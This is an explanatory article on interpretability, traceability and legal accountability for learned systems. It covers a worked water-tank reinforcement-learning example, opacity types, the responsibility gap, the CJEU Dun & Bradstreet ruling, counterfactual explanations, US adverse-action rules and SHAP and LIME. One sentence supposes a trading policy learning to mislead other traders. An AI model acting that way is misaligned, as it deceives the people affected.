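# Interpretability and traceability of deep learning and reinforcement learning under legal accountability

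## Why learned systems are hard to hold to account

Interpretability and traceability both help people find out why a computer system behaved as it did. Interpretability is how well a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records what a system did, which data, model version and settings it used, and who decided what. Courts, regulators and accident investigators need at least some of both because they have to establish what happened before they can say who is accountable.

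An investigator can in principle read a conventional program, find the line that produced the bad result and ask its author why it is there. In practice this was often hard. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) recall in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* that the hand-written rules of earlier decades' "expert systems" grew too complex for users to follow. Those rules still had authors, whereas no one writes the rules in deep learning and reinforcement learning, the methods behind most current AI. Engineers set a target and supply data or an environment to practise in, and a training program adjusts numbers until the results are good enough.

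### How a deep network learns

A deep network computes its output through many simple arithmetic steps. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and typically outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Even a modest network, with 100 inputs, two layers of 1,000 units and a single output, has about 1.1 million of them.

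Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will repay. The parameters start out random. The training program runs past borrowers through the network, compares the outputs with what those borrowers actually did, and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for every parameter, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up a little. The program moves each parameter a small step the other way:

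w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is the parameter, L is the loss and η is the step size. The program stops after many thousands of rounds, and the final parameter values are the model.

People chose which borrowers to include in this process, which facts about them to feed in, and what to count as an error, but nobody chose the weights. Each weight has its value because that value, combined with a million others, lowered the average error on those borrowers. A second run from a different random start would give different weights that predict about equally well. So the file contains no rule such as "refuse anyone who has missed two payments", even if the network behaves roughly as though it did. The network may also behave according to a rule that no one would have written. Beaudouin and colleagues mention an image classifier that mistook a dog for a wolf because there was snow in the picture.

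*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes prediction opacity, the difficulty of following the finished function, from learning opacity, the difficulty of following the process that produced it. The paper attributes learning opacity to properties also found in complex natural systems: sensitivity to starting conditions, feedback, and parts whose effect depends on their context. A tool that explains the finished function may therefore leave unexplained why training produced it. A court faces that question when it has to decide whether better training would have prevented an accident.

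### Reinforcement learning and a water tank

Reinforcement learning does without examples of the right answer. The learner acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. Take an invented controller, much smaller than anything a company would sell, for the pump that fills a water tank on the roof of a block of flats. Every hour it receives the *state*: the water level, the time and the price of electricity. It selects an *action*, pump on or pump off. The *reward* is minus the cost of that hour's electricity in pence, with another 100 off if the tank overflows or runs dry. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps a state to an action. The *value* of a state is the total reward the controller can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

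V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

In this example, the discount γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is 0.9. Power costs 10 pence an hour at five in the morning and 30 pence from seven, and the tank needs one hour of pumping before eight. Pumping at five gives a total reward of −10. Waiting until seven gives rewards of 0 at five and six and −30 at seven, for a discounted total of 0.81 × −30 = −24.3. Pumping at five therefore gives the higher total, even though its immediate reward is lower.

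No one tells the controller this. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the value of each action in each state, and corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[ r + γ·max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α is the step size. Suppose the controller estimates the value of pumping at −20, pumps at a cost of 10 pence, and arrives in a state whose best action it estimates at −5. The new target is −10 + 0.9 × (−5), or −14.5, and with α at 0.1 the estimate moves from −20 to −19.45. The policy results from a great many updates of this size. An engineer could print the estimates for three inputs as a table and check them, but fifty sensors produce too many states to list. Engineers therefore have a deep network produce the estimates, or the actions directly, and the pump controller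 becomes as hard to read as the bank's model.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning also brings difficulties that the bank's model lacks. Its actions can have delayed effects. If the tank runs dry at breakfast, the cause may have been leaving the pump off at four, and the reward signal does not identify that action. A learning controller also explores. It sometimes takes an action it rates as inferior, usually chosen at random, to test whether the rating is right. If it was exploring on the night of an accident, it may have acted as it did only because a random number fell below a threshold such as 0.05. If it keeps learning after installation, the version that caused the accident may no longer exist by morning. Freezing the policy before installation prevents both exploration and further learning, but the controller then cannot adapt.

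The last difficulty is that actions change later data, and freezing does not help with it. The bank's records of past borrowers stay the same whatever the network does during training, but the pump controller's data comes only from situations that its own actions led to. This feedback through the building's plumbing adds to the feedback that complicates all network training. If the controller learned early that a nearly full tank is safe, its data includes few cases of a half-empty one, and its estimates for that case are close to guesswork.

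### Three kinds of opacity

Suppose the controller runs the pump for hours one night when the tank is already full, and the water ruins the flat below. The tenant wants to know why, but may be unable to find out for several different reasons.

The standard classification of these reasons comes from a 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell. *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes its three kinds of opacity. The first is intentional concealment, where a developer keeps the training data, the algorithm or other components inside the organisation. The second is technical illiteracy, where the person asking lacks the knowledge to understand the model. The third is a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale, which remains even when everything is open and the reader is an expert.

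As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, Burrell separated these kinds of opacity because each needs a different remedy. A court can address concealment by ordering the manufacturer to hand over the files, and the tenant can address illiteracy by hiring an expert, but neither step makes a million weights readable. These kinds overlap a little. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that someone competent to understand a machine in principle may be unable to in practice because it has so many connections.

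A manufacturer with something to hide has an obvious reason to blame its system's complexity for what it doesn't disclose. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that technical opacity can help decision-makers avoid accountability, and that disclosing a system's objectives or training data allows meaningful scrutiny even when the model itself is hard to interpret. The water tank supports this. A judge who knows nothing about neural networks could see from its one-line reward that somebody set the penalty for a flood at 100 pence, little more than the cost of three hours of pumping at the peak rate.

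### Four questions about one flood

Writers use several overlapping terms for what the tenant wants. *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, by Mittelstadt, separates most of them by the question each one answers, which works better than comparing definitions. Suppose the flood happened because a level sensor had stuck at "half full".

| Term | Question about the flood | What would answer it |
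|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How does the controller get from level, hour and price to "pump on"? | A policy simple enough to read, or an analysis of the network |
| Explanation | Why did the pump run that night, in terms this person can use? | "The sensor stuck, so the controller went on filling a full tank" |
| Transparency | Who designed, tested and approved the controller, and under what rules? | Design documents, test reports, the contract with the building's owner |
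| Traceability | What did the controller receive and do, hour by hour, and in which version? | A time-stamped log, a saved copy of the policy, a list of changed settings |

This usage is not universal. Mittelstadt warns that the field has no broadly agreed definitions, and Beaudouin and colleagues treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms. For an investigation, the terminology matters less than whether the right data was recorded. Mittelstadt observes that nobody can compute an explanation after the event without it. If the log omits the sensor reading, even the best analysis of the network lacks the input it needs.

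An explanation also differs from the other three because it needs a recipient. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, ask why a certain car is red. Possible answers are that it reflects light of a certain wavelength, that someone painted it red, or that the dealer had no other colour. All of these can be true, but which one works as an explanation depends on whether the question comes up in a physics class or a car showroom. They count a reason as an explanation when it is relevant to the purpose of the question and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. The reason must approximate the truth but need not be strictly true.

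That last allowance suits a driver better than a court. In an example from Beaudouin and colleagues, the person supervising a semi-autonomous car needs to know only that the car has failed to recognise a cyclist, but whoever investigates the crash needs a detailed record of the decision process. Ward similarly writes in *Interpretability requirements*, a guide for safety-critical engineering, that developers mostly need to understand a model's overall logic, while accident investigators need to know why it made a particular decision. A rough explanation is risky for investigators because a plausible account of a wrong output is easy to produce and believe. They want a faithful explanation, meaning one that matches what actually produced the output.

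### What accountability adds

Holding someone to account takes more than finding out why the pump ran. Most of the literature on algorithms uses a definition of accountability from political science. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament, an audit office or a person's superior. The consequences may be a fine or damages, or only the embarrassment of explaining oneself on television, but if no consequences are possible, Bovens sees only a "non-committal provision of information".

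Under this definition, a manufacturer that posts the pump's logs on its website is transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular body has to examine them. The definition also requires the actor to be a person or organisation that can justify its conduct and bear a penalty. The controller can do neither, so the duty to explain falls on the building's owner, the installer or the developer, any of whom may understand the network no better than the tenant does.

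Such an actor can offer records. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues apply Bovens's model to algorithms and divide these records into two kinds. Records *from* a system describe what it did while running, and records *about* it describe how people commissioned, built, tested and monitored it. The distinction matters in court because different parts of a legal claim require different records.

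### Where opacity obstructs a legal claim

Suppose the tenant sues for negligence. The details vary by country, but a claimant usually has to prove what the defendant did, that it breached a legal duty, that the breach caused the damage, and that this kind of damage was foreseeable. Some other claims also require intent. Opacity makes some of these elements much harder to prove than others.

*Conduct* can mostly be established from records. A decent log shows whether the pump ran from midnight to three and who last changed its settings, however obscure the network is. The danger is that nobody kept a log. The EU's AI Act guards against this by requiring automatic logging in high-risk systems, as *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

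*Breach* concerns what people did, such as whether the developer tested the controller with faulty sensors, or whether the installer fitted a float switch, a cheap mechanical device that cuts the power when the water reaches the brim. The answers are in the defendants' own documents, so concealment is a bigger obstacle than complexity. Complexity still matters when a court has to decide how much testing is reasonable for a policy that no one can check by reading, and for many new uses there is little settled practice to compare with.

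*Causation* is the element that complexity makes hardest to prove. If the controller followed a written rule such as "pump when the level is below 60%", an expert could easily confirm that a sensor stuck at half full was enough to cause the flood. With a network, the expert has to restore the saved version, feed it the logged inputs with the false reading replaced by the true one, and see whether the pump stays off. This test works well and requires no understanding of the weights, only a complete log and a preserved copy. It can't be run if the controller has since overwritten itself. It also can't resolve a complaint about the training, because to learn whether a controller trained on faulty sensors would have stopped the pump, someone has to train one, and a second training run may yield a policy that differs in other ways too. The EU's new product liability rules respond to such difficulties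 by allowing courts, under certain conditions, to presume that a product was defective.

To decide *foreseeability*, courts generally ask whether harm of this kind was foreseeable. A tank overflowing because a sensor stuck is a familiar kind of harm. A claimant would probably fail if they had to show that someone could have predicted that this network would run the pump at that hour. How broadly to describe the harm is open to argument, though, and the stranger the learned behaviour, the stronger the defendant's case for a narrow description.

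*Intent* matters in fraud, market manipulation and some forms of discrimination, though not in the flood. A trading policy might learn to mislead other traders because doing so is profitable, without anyone having intended it. Courts look for intent in people, and the people involved may truthfully deny it. Better interpretability would expose the pattern but would not supply the missing intent, except perhaps in someone who saw the pattern and left the system running.

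### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Matthias (2004) argued that the problem with foreseeability is more than one of proof, and that learning machines cause some harms for which no person is responsible.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only with sufficient control over it, and control requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Ordinary machines meet this condition. The operator answers for normal use, and the manufacturer answers if the machine departs from its specification.
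3. The rules of a learning machine are not fixed in the factory. The machine can change them while it operates.
4. Manufacturer and operator are therefore unable, even in principle, to predict what it will do.
5. So neither can fairly be held morally responsible or liable for it.
6. Giving up such machines is not a realistic option.

Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for a growing class of machine actions. Almost two decades later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that this gap in responsibility still had no accepted solution and that there was now also a wider "responsibility crisis".

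The argument is much stronger for moral blame than for legal liability. Employers are liable for their employees' negligence, and in many countries the keepers of dangerous animals are liable for the harm the animals do, although neither can predict the particular act. So even if unpredictability excuses someone from moral blame, the law need not leave the loss with the victim. The claim about rules that change in operation also does not apply to a controller that stops learning before it is installed. Such a controller may still surprise its makers, but they could have tested the exact policy they installed.

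The most common reply is that people chose the system's objective, its data and where to use it. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that calling a system's effects unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". Doctors cannot foresee every outcome either, and the law still holds them to a standard of care. Someone judged the pump controller fit to run unattended above people's homes, and a court can examine the grounds for that judgment. Kroll calls it malpractice if those grounds amounted to little more than pointing a learning algorithm at some data.

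This answers much of Matthias's argument, though perhaps not all of it. It shows that somebody made choices, but not that anyone chose badly. One firm may have written the learning algorithm, a second set the reward and a third installed the pump, each with reasonable care, and the tenant's ceiling still came down. Where the law compensates only for fault, the tenant bears the loss. This narrower gap is real, but the law can close it by making someone liable without fault. Doing so means deciding who should carry the cost, and doesn't depend on learning anything new about neural networks.

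### Accountability without full interpretability

If responsibility attaches to human choices, the records of those choices matter more than the model's weights. Kroll even says that no system is wholly inscrutable. One can understand a system *intensionally*, through its goals and design, or *extensionally*, through its inputs, outputs and results, and neither requires explaining its inner mechanism.

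For the design route, Kroll lists questions an overseer should ask: who set the requirements and how, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, whether the bad outcome was peculiar to the chosen design, and how anyone knows that the system meets its requirements in use. Safety-critical industries already gather such answers in an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended.

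A well-known success of the extensional route is the news organisation ProPublica's examination of COMPAS, a risk score used in American bail decisions. ProPublica compared scores with later arrests and found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll traces the disparity to the district's arrest rates combined with a design requirement that a given score mean the same risk for both groups. The comparison was enough to expose the disparity. The remedy is to decide what the system should be required to do, which inspecting the model's internals would not have settled.

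Kroll later developed the idea in *Outlining Traceability* (2021), where traceability covers how a system worked, how it was created and for what purpose. The paper also found that engineers lack some of the tools they need to meet this requirement. To replay what a reinforcement learning controller did during the flood, an investigator needs the sensor readings, the exact version of the policy, any random numbers it drew and, if it was still learning, every update up to that night. Kroll insists that engineers can make any computer system reproducible in this way, and that failing to do so where it matters is again malpractice.

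Records can achieve only so much. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) examines the definitions in engineering standards, such as the US standards body NIST's principle that a security-relevant action should be traceable to whoever it was done for. A record can meet these definitions without establishing whether the action was justified. It may show that an engineer switched off the overflow alarm at 22:14, but not whether there was a good reason. Kroll acknowledges that an authority can hold all the data it needs and still fail to act, and that design records rarely reach the people who need them. Keeping records also changes the conduct they describe. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence of employees resisting the practices that record-keeping imposed on them.

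The more serious objection is that design documents and error rates can show whether a credit model is sound without showing why a particular applicant was refused. Kroll accepts this, but argues that an individual right to explanation does not remedy opacity, because it gives people little real understanding of their own case and does not address unfairness that appears only across groups. The applicant still has reason to want an explanation, having one refusal to contest and no access to the group figures.

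## A refused phone contract: the Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

EU law gives an applicant refused on the basis of an automated assessment a right to an explanation, though the courts took years to settle what the explanation must contain. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract costing €10 a month to a woman identified in court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments, and CK wanted to know how the company had reached its result.

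The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company challenged the order in court, arguing that everything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret. It lost in October 2019 and the judgment became final, but it still told her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again, and Vienna's administrative court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, what information the company had to give her. The CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the 2019 judgment.

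The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it had sent her a very good score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the advisory opinion that preceded the ruling, Richard de la Tour (2024) reported the Vienna court's view that the score plainly contradicted the profile behind the refusal, which treated her as unable to afford even €10 a month.

The Vienna court therefore wanted an explanation that CK could check. Its expert thought she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. For comparison, the expert also wanted details of at least 25 other people the company had scored by the same rule at about the same time. Judging by this list, the score came from an ordinary formula rather than a complex deep network, and a specialist could have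 followed it if the company had not concealed it.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where they rely on contract or consent, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to meaningful information about the logic of these decisions and their consequences.

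Credit scoring fits this scheme awkwardly because it splits the work between two companies. The agency can say that it only calculated a number and the phone operator made the decision, while the operator can say that it does not know how the agency calculated the number. The CJEU addressed this in its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023, about a German credit agency, by holding that calculating someone's probability of paying is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the result when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. That put the duty to explain on the agency. According to a briefing by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2025), SCHUFA did not determine how much the agency has to explain, which is the question CK's case answered.

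### What the company has to explain

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced. The GDPR's articles on automated decisions don't mention a right to an explanation. The phrase appears only in a recital, an introductory statement that helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself, and some scholars had argued that no such right existed. The CJEU relied on the purpose of the rules, reasoning that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

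The company must therefore describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", briefly and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must also be able to understand how the company used that data. The company must give this explanation even if the calculation is complex, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient.

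So the ruling rejected the company's position without adopting the expert's. A formula fails because, as Besold and Uckelman argued, an explanation has to work for the person who receives it. Full disclosure may even do harm. The law blog Data Protection Report cites research by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in which participants who received more information about an algorithm's inner workings showed worse judgement on average.

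The word "actually" in the ruling in effect requires the explanation to be faithful. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the result the company sent CK, the company has to explain the difference. However, the CJEU did not give her everything the expert thought she needed to verify the explanation. She can obtain her data and check it for errors, but she may have to trust the company's account of its formula unless a court or authority checks it. Supervisory authorities have the power to do so because the GDPR entitles them to all the information they need for their work.

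The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This form of explanation is optional, but it is the most practical guidance in the judgment.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule, because the interests in access and secrecy must be weighed case by case. A company that claims secrecy must now give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs those interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The authority or court must not refuse the applicant all information.

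Credit reference agencies have long disclosed which data they hold but refused to disclose how they weight it. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on consumer law, calls the ruling a first step because consumers still have no direct right to the weights. Arthur Cox advises companies to prepare a simple explanation to avoid having to disclose the algorithm. If companies follow that advice, most applicants will see only the simple explanation, and few judges will compare it with the algorithm.

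Data Protection Report raises further doubts about which authority would be responsible for a global business, how that authority would keep the trade secret safe, and whether its staff could understand what they received. It is also unclear what a company must provide if its own developers can't fully follow the model. The CJEU has ruled out complexity as an excuse but has not specified a method for explaining complex models.

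CK's dispute went back to Vienna to be decided, but the ruling also binds other national courts that face the same issue. One possible test is a complaint that the privacy group noyb made to the Swedish data protection authority after a request to Swedbank for information on how the bank calculates mortgage rates. Newer laws overlap with the ruling. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to an explanation when a lender assesses them by automated means, and Article 86 of the AI Act creates a similar right for some high-risk systems.

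### Proposals to change the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. It would have changed Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The change could also affect explanations under Article 15(1)(h), because that provision applies to the decisions Article 22 describes.

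Member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were unenthusiastic. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the restructuring in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 22 June, kept a narrower change that would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would help a phone operator justify automating its credit checks, but it would not by itself reduce what the operator or agency has to explain. The draft would also treat an access request as abusive if someone made it to provoke a refusal and then claim compensation, which was not CK's purpose.

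The industry association AAVIT reported in its update *Digital Omnibus* that Germany and seven other states had the item taken off the Council's agenda at the end of June. In *Digital rulebook* (2026), the Council of the EU announced an agreed position on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the institutions can begin only then. In the meantime, Articles 15 and 22 apply as the CJEU has interpreted them.

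### Counterfactual explanations

The CJEU's suggestion closely resembles a method that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). A counterfactual explanation describes which changes to the inputs would have changed the output. An example is "We refused you on an income of €1,400 and would have accepted you on €1,800."

Many different changes would usually turn a refusal into an acceptance, and most of them are useless to the applicant, who gains nothing from hearing that a millionaire would have got the phone. The method therefore searches for the altered applicant who is closest to the real one:

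arg min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ is the altered data, f is the model and y′ is the output the applicant wanted. The first term grows as f(x′) moves away from y′, and the second, d, grows as x′ moves away from x. λ sets the weight of the first term, and the program raises it until the output is close enough to y′.

The result depends on how d measures distance. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend adding up the changes after dividing each by the typical spread of that input:

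d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of income is the median distance between each person's income and the median income. Without dividing each change by the MAD of its variable, a change of €400 would count as 200 times larger than a change of two years.

None of this requires anyone to read the model's weights. With a deep network, the program can use gradients, as in training, but it keeps the weights fixed and changes the inputs. Anyone with the saved model can check the answer by running the altered data through it once. Few other explanations of a network are so easy to verify, but the check works only if the company has kept the version that made the decision.

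### A score with three inputs

Suppose an invented agency scores phone customers like this:

score = 300 + income ÷ 10 + 20 × years at address − 60 × late bills

Income is measured in euros per month, and late bills are counted over the past two years. The operator accepts anyone with 500 points or more. An applicant earns €1,400, moved house a year ago and has never paid a bill late. She scores 300 + 140 + 20 − 0 = 460, so the operator refuses her.

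She is 40 points short, and either a higher income or a longer stay at her address would have made up the difference. Suppose the MAD is €500 for income and four years for time at an address.

| | Income | Years at address | Late bills | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | €1,400 | 1 | 0 | 460 | |
| With a higher income | €1,800 | 1 | 0 | 500 | 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8 |
| With a longer stay | €1,400 | 3 | 0 | 500 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 |

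Both changes are minimal in the sense that any smaller change to the same input would leave her below 500. The search returns the longer stay because 0.5 is less than 0.8. (Another €200 and one more year would also do, at a distance of 0.65.)

If the agency measures the spread among younger customers, who move more often, it might find a MAD of two years for the address and the same €500 for income. The distance for the longer stay would then rise to 1.0, and the search would return the higher income instead. The applicant would receive a different explanation even though neither she nor the formula had changed.

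### What the applicant can contest

The data is the most useful thing for her to contest. If the agency tells her that three years at her address would have been enough, and she has lived there for four, she can send proof and demand a correction. Her score then becomes 520, and the operator should accept her. She can also ask for a human to consider something the formula leaves out, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

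An explanation of this kind would probably have helped CK, because Dun & Bradstreet could hardly have told her both that her score was very good and what would have put her over the threshold.

She is in a much weaker position if her data is correct and her complaint is about the rule. She can learn from the counterfactual that she was refused because of a recent move, but not whether people who have just moved are worse at paying their phone bills. They may be, but the agency may also have found only a weak correlation in old data, or the rule may mostly penalise students and migrants. To find out, someone would need repayment records for many customers, as ProPublica needed arrest records to examine COMPAS.

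She also can't tell why the agency chose one counterfactual over another. It might leave her address out of the search because, reasonably, she can't quickly add two years of residence, or because it would rather not discuss the address. A letter that mentioned only income would fall short of the CJEU's standard, since she must be able to understand which data the agency used. But the agency might well meet the standard by listing all three inputs and giving only the income counterfactual. She would then know that her address counted, but not that two more years there would have been enough.

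The obvious remedy is to require several counterfactuals, but agencies have a reason to resist it. The two in the table are enough to work out that a year at an address counts as much as €200 of monthly income. A few more would reveal most of a formula this simple and reopen the dispute over the trade secret.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing Regulation B, a lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The duty covers both human and automated decisions, so American applicants don't first have to prove that a machine made the decision.

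The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that a lender can find the reasons behind a score by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. Suppose those applicants averaged 160 points for income, 60 for their address and −20 for late bills. The applicant above received 140, 20 and 0. She is 20 points behind on income and 40 behind on her address, so the main reason is "length of residence", an entry on Regulation B's sample form.

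That notice gives the factor that hurt her most, which the income counterfactual would have left out, but not how long a stay would have been enough. The commentary also allows lenders to compare her with all applicants, and the different averages could change the order of the reasons. Neither the notice nor the counterfactual shows whether the factor deserves its weight.

The American position on complex models resembles the CJEU's. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a 2022 circular that lenders are not excused from the duty to give reasons because their algorithms are too complicated to explain. A 2023 circular added that lenders may not pick the nearest item on the sample form if it does not reflect the actual reason. The Bureau can withdraw these circulars because they are guidance, but the duty is in the statute and only Congress can remove it.

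The Bureau has been less protective of applicants who object to the rule itself. In November 2025 it proposed to remove from Regulation B the "effects test", which allows a challenge to a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The proposal kept the duty to give reasons, so an applicant would still learn that her length of residence counted against her, but she would lose one of the few legal grounds for challenging its use.

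A lender with a simple points formula can read the reasons for a decision from the formula. Lenders with more complex models often estimate the reasons with Shapley values, which divide the model's output among its inputs. The accuracy of the notice then depends on whether those estimates reflect how the model produced its output.

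## Feature attribution methods under test

A feature attribution method gives each input a score for its contribution to an output. Lenders use the scores to find reasons for a refusal, and engineers use them to check whether a model relies on inputs it should ignore. The best-known methods are Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients. Since 2018, a growing number of studies have tested whether the scores match what the model does.

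### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of cooperation. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates them with a parliament of 100 seats, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law together, but none can alone. The calculation adds the parties to a coalition one at a time, in every possible order, and gives a point to whichever party completes the majority. Each party earns the point in a third of the orders, so the party with 2 seats has the same Shapley value as the larger parties.

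For a model, the inputs take the place of the parties:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, S is a subset of F that excludes input i, and v(S) is the model's average output given only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of F in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the method SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, one per input, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores and a base value sum to the output, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

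For a points formula with independent inputs, each SHAP score is the input's weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. If the average is taken over applicants who only just passed, SHAP therefore gives the invented phone applicant the same point differences as Regulation B's comparison, such as −40 for her address.

This shortcut doesn't work for complex models. Twenty inputs form more than a million groups, so a version called Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of them. Most models also can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from a background set of other people, usually treating the inputs as independent. Some of the resulting applicants are unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old who has lived at the same address for 30 years.

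### Two flags and the but-for test

Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with a missed payment or a court judgment for debt, and an applicant has both. A refusal counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0, and the background is a person with neither.

| Order of adding the flags | Missed payment | Court judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 1 | 0 |
| Court judgment first | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

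Each flag gets 0.5, although removing either one alone would change nothing.

The usual legal test of causation is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Here the lender would have refused her for either the missed payment or the judgment alone, so neither flag passes the test, although together they are the whole reason for the refusal. The same problem arises when two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, and many courts make an exception to the test in such cases. Shapley values avoid the problem by dividing the attribution between the two flags.

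If the model instead refuses only people with both flags, the first flag added contributes 0 and the other contributes 1, so each again gets a SHAP score of 0.5. But each flag now passes the but-for test, because clearing either one would get the applicant her loan. Her SHAP scores are the same under both rules, so she could not tell from them whether clearing one flag would be enough. A counterfactual explanation would show her whether it would.

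### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case. It works as follows:

1. Divide the case into parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a message or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered versions by removing parts at random.
3. Run the model on every version.
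4. Give more weight to versions that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few terms. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the complex model, x is the original case, z is an altered version of x, and z′ lists the parts of z. D measures distance, σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and Ω penalises long explanations.

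In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a classifier separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", a fault that the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

The result can depend heavily on σ. For the applicant with two flags under the first rule, suppose we run each of the four combinations of flags once and measure distance by the number of flags removed. Each flag then gets a coefficient of about 0.06 when σ is 1, 0.36 when σ is 2, and 0.5 when σ is very large. A small σ therefore gives a result close to the but-for answer, and a large σ gives one close to the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make this kind of regression return Shapley values exactly,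 and Kernel SHAP uses those weights.

### Integrated gradients

LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the model's outputs. Integrated gradients also uses the gradients of those outputs with respect to the input, which software can compute for any ordinary deep network.

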